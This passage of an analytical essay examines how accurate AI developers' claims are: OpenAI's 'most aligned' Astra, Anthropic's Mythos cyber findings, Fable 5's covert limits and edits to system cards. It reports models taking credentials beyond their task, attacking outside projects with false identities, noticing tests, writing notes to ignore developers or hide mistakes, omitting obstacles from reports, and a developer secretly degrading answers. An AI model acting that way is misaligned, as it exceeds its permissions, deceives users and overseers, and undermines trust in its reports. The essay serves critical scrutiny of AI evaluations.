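| Caused an unwanted outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Got a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data labels in a test by Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

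Astra did better than Sol on all five, which supports the narrower claim in the card's overview that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". It also had a failure rate of zero on two tests outside the table. It never tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action, and it never followed improper instructions left on a message board. But it still misbehaved at times in simulations of ordinary work. In the coding simulations, it once took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, when the user had asked it only to investigate duplicate notifications. It also got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

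The UK AI Security Institute ran a test much closer to the July break-in. It gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked open-source software projects that were not part of the task, and in some runs it invented false identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often wrote that the environment might be fake, so the institute could not tell whether it would attack a real project. Even so, Astra behaved worse in this simulation than a reader would expect if they took the 0% to cover difficult hacking tasks.

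#### Did Astra know it was a test?

Critics also questioned the good results, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it expects someone to check. Apollo Research, an external evaluator, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. That caveat applies to Apollo's own 0.17% result in the table above.

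Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the "most aligned" claim "irresponsible, to put it lightly", because OpenAI knew that its most important evidence was questionable. In the same article, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face incident, was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to almost nothing. Greenblatt suspected that OpenAI had suppressed those particular kinds without changing what caused them. The timing gave some grounds for suspicion, because OpenAI said in a safety post before the launch that it had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks after the incident and strengthened its alignment training.

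In the card, OpenAI replies that it built no training exercises to match the planted-flag test. Its training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in general, and the test measured whether the effect carried over. OpenAI also built two of the other tests, including the one on warnings, after Astra's training was complete, so practice for one famous failure would not easily explain Astra's improvement on them.

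The evidence on awareness is also more mixed than the critics suggest. When Astra reasoned about being tested in the planted-flag test, it mostly considered whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built, and attacked it anyway in more than half of the runs. So noticing a test does not by itself make a model behave well. However, Astra writes down less of its reasoning than Sol, so it may have recognised the trap without mentioning it. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor, and Transformer credited the company with devoting much of the card to unflattering results on this.

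Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the card to expand on these limits and clarify how the planted-flag test related to training. The company already knew that "most aligned" was a risky phrase for anyone to use. Miles Brundage, its former policy researcher, thought there was too much uncertainty for companies to make such claims, and noted that Anthropic had said similar things.

#### What OpenAI disclosed later

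On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its models and a procedure for reporting more. In one, an unreleased model from the Astra family had written itself notes instructing it to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such notes, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported that one told the model to "feel no obligation to be subservient". During training, Sol had left itself notes about concealing mistakes. Other models had invented earnings figures, uploaded files to public websites and used an internal software store as a message board.

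These cases provide little direct evidence about the version of Astra that customers were using, since the only case tied to the Astra family involved a different version. But they make the superlative look premature. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "responsibly scale at maximum speed". OpenAI did not have to publish the cases, and a rival that publishes nothing may look more aligned as a result.

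Twelve days later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the new model had become less honest about its actions and worse at asking for permission. OpenAI had advertised both qualities in GPT-6 Astra. The cancellation suggests that such gains can easily be lost from one version to the next. It also counts in OpenAI's favour, because it shows that the company's tests can still catch a badly behaved model and that the company will act on the result.

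GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that similar scores from a more capable model mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

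#### An unsupported claim beside an accurate one

The 0% figure and the superlative fail in different ways. The 0% is accurate and meets the other premises fairly well. A company deciding how much access to give Astra could easily take it as a general sign that the model respects limits, but the institute's simulation is a good reason to hesitate. OpenAI could have added that the result came from one kind of trap and that outside testers had seen Astra overstep in another.

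In its launch post, OpenAI called Astra "the world's most aligned model", but nobody has shown that this is accurate. OpenAI could not have known it from a table in which five of the six alignment results included no rival model for comparison. Further down the same post, OpenAI twice used a more defensible phrase, "our most aligned model".

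## Claims of danger said to outrun the evidence

When OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the world's most aligned model, it made Astra sound safer than its published tests could show. Critics also accuse developers of the opposite, describing a model as more dangerous than their tests support. Such a warning can work as an advertisement, even though danger ought to put customers off, because a model that can break into well-defended computers must also be very capable. Tal Kollender, who runs the security firm Remedio, called the label "too dangerous to release" a "marketing flex" that signals power to investors, according to Mashable's *Is Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing a PR stunt?* (2026).

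A developer can still have good reasons to warn people before it can prove its case. Security researchers conventionally give software maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, because publishing sooner would help criminals. A company whose model has just found many such flaws can therefore show little of its evidence when a warning would be most useful. If it waits, a rival may release a similar model before anyone has prepared. But if it warns people and turns out to be wrong, other companies will have spent money on urgent defences they didn't need, and fewer people will listen next time.

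The best-documented dispute of this kind is about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release to the public. Instead, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic stated in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. It had chosen to hold the model back largely because of the model's hacking skills. Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve had called the heads of large banks to an emergency meeting about the model.

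### Where "thousands" came from

Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had already turned up thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and that no major operating system or web browser was free of them. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to crash a program or take over a machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post published the same day, explained how Anthropic had arrived at the number. The model had rated each flaw's severity, and security contractors had then checked 198 of its reports by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%.

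Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that they could not be certain about the remaining flaws. If the same results held for those, they expected more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands more high-severity ones. Anthropic presented this projection as a finding in its announcement.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim rested on "just 198 manual reviews". The bigger problem is how Anthropic selected the 198 reports. It sent reviewers the most serious-looking flaws first, so the sample may not represent the rest. If the reports had been picked at random, the 89% would have a margin of error of four or five percentage points.

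The article also pointed out that Anthropic itself said one of the showcased flaws, a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, was not critical. But the article wrongly reported that the model could not exploit any of the flaws it found in the core of Linux. That was true only of attacks from outside the machine. Carlini and colleagues reported nearly a dozen working attacks by a user with an ordinary account on the machine.

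Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer, noted that Anthropic had left out how often the model raised false alarms, how it compared with existing security tools, and how much human review its results had needed. Khlaaf told Mashable that Anthropic had used "purposely vague language". Mashable asked Anthropic about these concerns several times and got no reply.

Carlini and colleagues partly answered the last question in the technical post, writing that the model had found almost all of the flaws without help after a single instruction, although staff worked with it to turn some browser flaws into more serious attacks. A bigger gap is the missing comparison with older models or ordinary automated tools. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings, but readers can't tell how much of this to credit to Mythos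 Preview without knowing what those alternatives would have found for the same money.

Anthropic withheld most of the details because maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. As a partial substitute, it published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short string calculated from a document, and changing a single letter of the document changes the string. When Anthropic publishes one of these reports, anyone can check that the company already had it in April. But a hash can't show that a flaw is serious, and in April Anthropic had published hashes for only a small fraction of the flaws it claimed.

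In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz openly took Anthropic's word, arguing that the claims would "quickly and obviously backfire" if they weren't real. Some of the world's largest software companies are using the model on their own code, so this is a good argument that the claims weren't invented. It is weaker against exaggeration, because partners with free credits and early access to the model have less reason to expose it.

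### The 181 successes in Firefox

Anthropic's most quoted test used Mozilla's Firefox browser. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in version 147, and Mozilla had fixed them in version 148. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes from version 147 and asked it to turn them into working attacks, with five attempts per group. Of the 250 attempts, 181 (72.4%) gained full control of the test program and another 29 gained partial control.

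Anthropic explained in the system card that the test program left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what an intruder can reach, and other layers of protection. It also disclosed that almost every successful attempt had relied on the same two flaws, so it ran the test again without them. It charted the results of both versions, and hugobowne gives the figures in *Firefox 147*.

| Model | Full control, all flaws | Full or partial control, all flaws | Full control, two flaws removed | Full or partial control, two flaws removed |
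|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | About 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

The security blogger Davi Ottenheimer called the fall to 4.4% a "total collapse" in flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, and argued that without the two flaws, nobody could distinguish Mythos Preview from the older Sonnet 4.6.

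That argument leaves out partial successes. Anthropic scored full control as 1 and partial control as 0.5. Removing the two easiest flaws lowers Mythos Preview's average from 0.78 to 0.45, while Sonnet 4.6 averages 0.06 without them. Mythos Preview therefore kept a large lead over the older models. But partial control is not a working attack, and Mythos Preview rarely produced a working attack without those two flaws.

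Ottenheimer's complaint about presentation is stronger. Carlini and colleagues reported the 181 successes in their post without giving the second result beside them. They also wrote that all the attacks they discussed had worked against fully protected systems, which doesn't fit a test without the sandbox. According to Ottenheimer, the Cloud Security Alliance and two other organisations then repeated the 181 and the 72% in a 29-page briefing for security chiefs, without mentioning the 4.4%. A reader could easily conclude that the model turns most browser flaws into working attacks, which the second test contradicts. Anthropic could have prevented this by saying in its post that nearly all the successes used the same two flaws.

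Ottenheimer also noted that the word "fuzzer" never appears in the card. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes, and security teams have used them for years to find flaws cheaply. Carlini and colleagues did discuss fuzzers in the technical post, and wrote that every fuzzer had missed the FFmpeg flaw. That example suggests the model can find flaws that fuzzers can't, but a single example doesn't replace a comparison of the two on equal terms.

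### AISLE's test of small models

AISLE, a start-up with its own AI system for finding software flaws, questioned whether the work needed a model like Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, describes giving eight small, cheap models a piece of code from the operating system FreeBSD that contained a 17-year-old flaw Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (word fragments). The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model worked it out fully and another partly, but a third, which had done well on FreeBSD, labelled the code "robust".

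Fort stated the test's limits clearly. AISLE gave the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, while Mythos Preview started from the whole program. The small models had no tools for running code, and AISLE did not ask them to build a working attack.

After publication, a reader found another weakness by trying one of the models on the repaired FreeBSD code, where it still reported a flaw. AISLE then ran six models on the repaired code three times each. They raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

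False alarms matter a lot when a model has to search a whole program. If ten of a program's 10,000 pieces of code were faulty, a model that flagged all ten and two-thirds of the sound pieces would produce 10 correct reports and 6,660 wrong ones. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, since newly repaired code looks a lot like faulty code, but people or other software would still have to sort the reports.

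Fort replies that a well-built system around the model does the sorting and matters more than the model. AISLE has some evidence for this view. In a discussion under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort wrote that AISLE had found six flaws in curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, after Mythos Preview had found one. That result suggests AISLE's whole system works well, but it doesn't show that the small models could have searched FreeBSD or OpenBSD by themselves.

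AISLE's caveats were easily lost when others repeated its result. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, which argued that Mythos Preview was only an incremental advance, counted the experiment twice, crediting it once to AISLE and once to the head of the AI company Hugging Face. A reader pointed out that the head of Hugging Face had only been quoting AISLE. Newport also cited a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. The newer model therefore failed about half as often, though the gain in score may look modest.

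### From 6,202 reported flaws to about 3,900

Anthropic supplied many of the missing numbers six weeks after the launch. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 22 May, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, reported 23,019 possible flaws, and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

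Anthropic applied the second rate to all 6,202 flaws, which gives about 3,870, and reported that the model was on track for "nearly 3,900" serious ones. This is still a projection, but it is based on almost nine times as many reviews as the April projection. Even if only half of the 6,202 proved serious, that would be about 3,100, so the claim of "thousands" has held up reasonably well. In the update, Anthropic also answered Khlaaf's question about false alarms, which made up 9.4% of the reports reviewed.

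However, it did not confirm the April figures on severity. If reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating 89% of the time, roughly 89% or more of the 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical should have stayed in those categories, which would be at least 5,500. The model's severity ratings were evidently less accurate than the first 198 reviews had suggested, and Anthropic did not mention the change in its update.

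In April, Ottenheimer complained that no Glasswing partner had confirmed any specific finding. By late May, Anthropic had reported that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high or critical flaws in their own software. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, and Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them high or critical. Ottenheimer replied that Mozilla's security notice for Firefox 150 credited Anthropic with only three catalogued vulnerabilities. Both counts could be correct, because software makers don't always publish a separate entry for each flaw they fix, but outsiders can check only the smaller count.

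Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that most of the reports were recent and that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overwhelmed. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the prominent security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and saw "something fishy about the data". Anthropic's explanation for the low number of patches is plausible, but the company had still published few details, so Schneier's objection that it was asking people to trust it was fair.

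Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. This was an overstatement, because XBOW (2026), a company that uses AI to test websites for security flaws, had reported in May that in its own tests Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6.

### What the public ledger shows

Anthropic now publishes a running count of its findings and a ledger that lists flaws individually. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) audited both nearly five months after the launch. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 were in the ledger. Software makers had fixed 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

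The withdrawals led Garrity to question Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. But withdrawn entries made up 9% of the ledger, which does not by itself contradict that figure. The number of fixes is also a poor measure of how many findings were real, because maintainers had not yet dealt with most of the reports.

The audit's findings on severity are more damaging. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may have an incentive to play down flaws in their own work, but they know how people use their software and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code.

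Garrity also found that Anthropic's running count showed 421 patched flaws, more than double the 202 in the ledger. Slow updating may explain some of the gap, since Anthropic had filled in the ledger only twice by then. Still, a company that publishes a ledger so outsiders can check its claims should make sure the totals agree.

By November the count was much larger, according to the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains.

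| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | All severities, from all Claude models |
| Reported by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Sent to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the November figures include less serious flaws and other Claude models. In both, maintainers had patched about one in seven or eight of the flaws they had received. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without outside review, and it warns on the dashboard that some of these may be false alarms.

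Anthropic explains that the 94.2% includes real flaws that someone else had already reported, as well as flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because attackers could not normally reach them. It describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slower sign of impact. In November 2026, outsiders could count hundreds of patches, but not yet thousands.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

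The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provided the first independent evidence. Its April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up over earlier models. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that it was the first AI system to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

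But that network had no active defenders, and the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. Anthropic also reported in its system card that, in tests by outside partners, the model had failed to complete a simulation of industrial equipment and had found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Ottenheimer considered these failures the "real threat assessment" and thought they belonged at the top of every report.

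One of those limits no longer applied by May, when the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the institute's industrial simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

The institute estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. GPT-5.5's result supports Anthropic's warning that other developers would soon have similar models, but it also makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional than the launch suggested.

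Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguished finding a flaw from exploiting it (turning it into a working attack), two skills that the launch had presented together. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

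The newer benchmarks also help answer the objection that the Firefox successes depended on two flaws. One benchmark, ExploitGym, contains 898 real flaws from several kinds of software, and Mythos Preview performed best on it in the results Anthropic reported in May. Anthropic supported its development, which is a reason for some caution, but academic researchers built and published it.

Epoch considered the evidence on finding vulnerabilities much less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of high or critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with the same budget.

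The result from curl supports the same conclusion. Its maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code, and Mythos Preview found one more flaw, of low severity. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. Epoch thought the model's main advantages over older models in finding flaws were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged how important each flaw was. VulnCheck's later audit casts some doubt on the second advantage, because software maintainers disagreed with many of Claude's ratings.

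### Which criticisms still stand

Anthropic's warning was more justified than its evidence in April could show. Outside tests have since confirmed a large jump in the ability to exploit flaws, and reviewers have confirmed more than a thousand serious flaws. These findings refute the claim that the announcement was only marketing. The decision to limit access also looks reasonable in hindsight, and the limits were temporary, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June.

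Anthropic chose to emphasise the weaker part of its case. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who also work at Anthropic, wrote that the model's ability to build complete attacks had worried them most in testing. But the announcement led with the number of flaws found, which was based on the model's own ratings and was hard for outsiders to check. Khlaaf's request for a comparison with existing tools on equal terms remains largely unanswered. The complaint about severity has grown stronger since the launch, because later ratings by reviewers and by maintainers were both lower than the model's own.

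The 181 successes come closest to meeting all five premises for an accurate statement that misleads. The number was correct, security professionals repeated it in advice to companies, and a short addition would have shown how much it depended on two flaws. The claim of "thousands" is a different problem, because Anthropic didn't know in April whether it was true. Anthropic could have said more accurately that the model had reported thousands of serious flaws and that reviewers had agreed with its ratings in 89% of the 198 cases they had checked, which would have been nearly as alarming.

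### The espionage report

Anthropic had faced a similar dispute in November 2025, when it reported stopping a cyber-espionage campaign in which attackers used Claude to do most of the work. Tom's Hardware later described Anthropic's claim to have foiled the first AI hacking attempts as part of a pattern of alarming publications that also served as sales pitches.

Critics complained that the report lacked indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruders have attacked them.

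A developer can reasonably withhold some of this, because the records of an attack may identify victims or help others copy it. Attackers who use common tools may also leave few distinctive traces. But indicators would mainly have shown that a break-in took place, not how much of it Claude carried out without human direction, which was the most striking part of the claim. To check that, an independent investigator would need to see the attackers' conversations with the model. The claims about Mythos Preview are easier to test, because outsiders can examine the flaw behind each patch that a maintainer publishes.

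## Important facts placed where few readers look

A developer can publish a fact without the people it affects learning of it. A council that closes a road might print the decision in its official gazette, where a journalist or a shopkeeper can find it and object. It also has to put a sign at the turning, because drivers don't read the gazette. A system card puts facts on the public record, much as the gazette does, but a customer in the middle of a task needs a message in the product itself about what has happened to their request.

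Meta published information about the Llama 4 version it had tested, but in small print that most readers missed. In June 2026, Anthropic built a limit into Claude Fable 5 that users could not see in the product, even if they looked for it.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with several new restrictions. Separate AI systems called classifiers screened requests for questions about hacking, biology or chemistry. When they found one, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a message about the switch.

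Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* traces the outcry over Fable 5 to page 13 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic stated there that it would also limit the model on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", which means building the most advanced language models. Fable 5 would answer these requests less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user.

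The original passage, which Willison quoted at length, lists some of the methods. Anthropic could change the request before the model read it, or use a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction. It could also slightly adjust the model's parameters through extra training. The passage gives pretraining pipelines, AI chip design, and the infrastructure for training a model across many machines as examples of affected work.

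Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. For those few organisations, the affected share could be much larger. If 1,000 organisations each sent 10,000 requests, the limit would affect 3,000 of the ten million. If all 3,000 came from one organisation, that would be 30% of its requests. The real share would be lower, because AI companies probably send far more requests than the average customer, but the 0.03% figure is still a poor guide to how often the limit would affect someone who trains models for a living.

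The passage also gave a reason, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces. Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it was unsure how serious the risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A built-in limit would also stop people willing to ignore the terms.

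### What the launch post left out

In its launch post, Anthropic promised to discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn". It then covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), but did not mention the limits on AI development. Anthropic referred readers to the card for its "wider suite of safeguards", but the card called the limits on AI development "new interventions", so they belonged in the post's list. The word "each" was therefore wrong, and this part of the complaint concerns an inaccurate statement as well as a badly placed fact.

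Other sentences in the post were accurate but made the omission worse. Anthropic wrote that users would be told whenever Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5. It added that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5, the version for vetted customers. This could easily be true on average, because 0.03% of traffic would barely change the result. But the hidden limit involved no switch, so an engineer who asked for help with a training pipeline and saw no message would naturally have concluded that the answer was Fable 5's best.

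The press could easily repeat the same incomplete list. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported on launch day that Fable 5 passed some cyber, biology, chemistry and distillation requests to Opus 4.8. The card's executive summary would not have filled the gap, since Anthropic named only biology and cybersecurity as examples of what the new safeguards covered.

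### Two days of protest

Within hours of the release, researchers were criticising the passage on social media. Shortly after midnight, Willison linked to a post by Jonathon Ready under the title "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know".

Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, accepted that Anthropic had the right to restrict hacking and biology openly, even if the filters were frustrating. On Interconnects, Lambert objected to the secrecy of the limits on AI research and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier for AI research, as it had for the other subjects, and suspected that the limits were really meant to protect its lead over competitors.

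Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken answers about machine-learning research without telling the user, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Ball also thought the policy strengthened the claim, which safety advocates usually reject, that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs", as quoted by Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

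Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, objected mainly to who would gain power. If the aim was to slow down AI that improves itself, Howard argued, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it. In Howard's view, Anthropic was doing the opposite, which would let the most advanced work continue and widen the gap between Anthropic and everyone else. Howard does not want such research to slow down, but argued that Anthropic's policy did not fit its stated goal. Anthropic could reply that it trusts its own safeguards more than other companies', which is consistent with the reason it gave, but outsiders have to take its word for that.

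By 11 June Anthropic had backed down. It told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's fuller explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the warning disappears, so it would have needed time to make one robust. It said it chose an invisible safeguard, which could be narrower, because it wanted to release the model quickly without blocking many harmless requests.

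This is a real technical problem, and solving it openly had a drawback. A spokesperson told Goldman that the classifiers might wrongly flag more harmless requests. Under the revised system, a flagged request in Anthropic's apps goes to an Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over. Some people who would have received a slightly weaker answer from Fable 5 may now get no answer until they change their software.

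The reversal dealt with the secrecy, but Howard's objection applies equally to a visible limit. Willison welcomed the change but still wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. DeepLearning.AI, in *Behold Mythos!*, compared the remaining policy to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing applications. Lambert praised Anthropic for acting quickly but thought the change did not fully restore trust.

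### Did disclosure fail or work?

The critics learned about the limit from Anthropic's own card. Without it, a researcher would have had to notice that Fable 5 was unusually poor at a narrow set of tasks, then rule out that the model was simply bad at them. Few people could have compared its answers with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed the limit on launch day, experts objected, and the company changed the product within about two days. If companies conclude that candour only brings trouble, the next one may not disclose such a limit in its card.

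That defence is strong for the public record but weaker for the individual user. A reader could learn from page 13 that Anthropic weakened some answers, but not which ones. An engineer who received a poor design for a training cluster on 9 June could not tell whether the limit had caused it or the model had made an ordinary mistake. Anyone working on machine learning now had a reason to distrust a disappointing answer, even if the limit never affected them.

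If the passage had been at the top of the launch post, customers could have chosen another model for their AI research, and Anthropic's list would have covered "each" safeguard, as promised. But customers still would not have known when the limit had affected their work. They could learn that only from a message in the product, which Anthropic eventually added.

The argument about probing applies to those messages, but it does not explain why the launch post did not mention the limit. Anthropic had already described the limit in a public document, and a rival trying to get around it would be among the most likely to read that document closely. Mentioning the limit in general terms in the post would have given such a rival almost no new information.

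Anthropic's system singled out particular requests and made the model perform worse on them than it could, while the customer paid for Fable 5. A defender might add that every developer shapes its models in ways customers cannot see. Training can make a model cautious on one subject and clumsy on another, and developers don't notify customers when it does. However, a weakness from training affects every user, so outsiders can find it by testing the model.

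According to the card, Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the limits during development and interviewed them about possible objections. Early prototypes of the limits had caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model, and Anthropic checked that the launched version did not increase these signs. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. By contrast, the customers whose answers Anthropic planned to weaken had to find the explanation on page 13 of the card.

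If the five premises hold, the card was accurate and the launch post mostly accurate. Readers of the post had good reason to infer that Anthropic would tell them about any new restriction on their requests, but that inference was false, and it mattered a great deal to a small group of customers. One sentence in the post would have corrected it, even if safe notices for individual requests took longer to build. Anthropic's failure was therefore in how it informed customers, rather than in the card.

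### Edits after publication

A fact can also become hard to find when a developer changes a document after people have read it. Early and later readers then have different information under the same title, and both groups may be unaware of this.

In a small example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 with a card that described it as "not a frontier model", then removed that sentence the same month. The scope of the Seoul promises depended on the word "frontier". OpenAI still published a safety report for GPT-4.5, but in April it used the same phrase to justify publishing none for GPT-4.1.

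Removing the sentence may well have made the card more accurate. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but the company's reasoning models did better on many tests, so either description was defensible. But when a company removes a sentence without a dated explanation, most later readers will not know it existed, and those who do cannot tell whether the company corrected a mistake, changed its mind, or dropped a phrase that was awkward for a product launch.

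A year later, Anthropic recorded its edits to the Claude Opus 4.6 card in a dated change log on the second page. One edit concerned the same word, "frontier". In the earlier card for Opus 4.5, the company had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It did so to keep its compliance from depending on difficult judgements about a model's abilities, such as those in the later staff survey on Opus 4.6. Anthropic left out "frontier" when it repeated the promise in the Opus 4.6 card, then restored the word on 10 February 2026.

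The correction narrowed the promise. Under the misquoted version, Anthropic would have had to publish a report on any model that surpassed Opus 4.5, including a small, cheap one that it did not consider a frontier model. Readers who suspect Anthropic of backing out of a commitment can check, because the log gives both wordings and cites the earlier card as the source. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, since Anthropic published the sabotage report on that model the same day.

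The two Anthropic logs cover changes of very different importance.

| Card | Date in log | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | 70.7% on MMMU-Pro, a test using images | 70.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 February 2026 | Promise covers "all future models" above Opus 4.5 | "all future frontier models" |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 March 2026 | 83.97% on BrowseComp, a web-search test | 83.73% |
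| Fable 5 | 11 June 2026 | First version of the AI-development limits, wording not given | Requests go to an Opus model |
| Fable 5 | 25 June 2026 | Alignment risk "low" in the executive summary | "very low" |

The BrowseComp entry counts in Anthropic's favour, because few customers would have noticed if the company had left the old score in place. An improved check for cheating had found three more problems that the model solved in unintended ways, so Anthropic marked those answers wrong and lowered the model's score a month after release.

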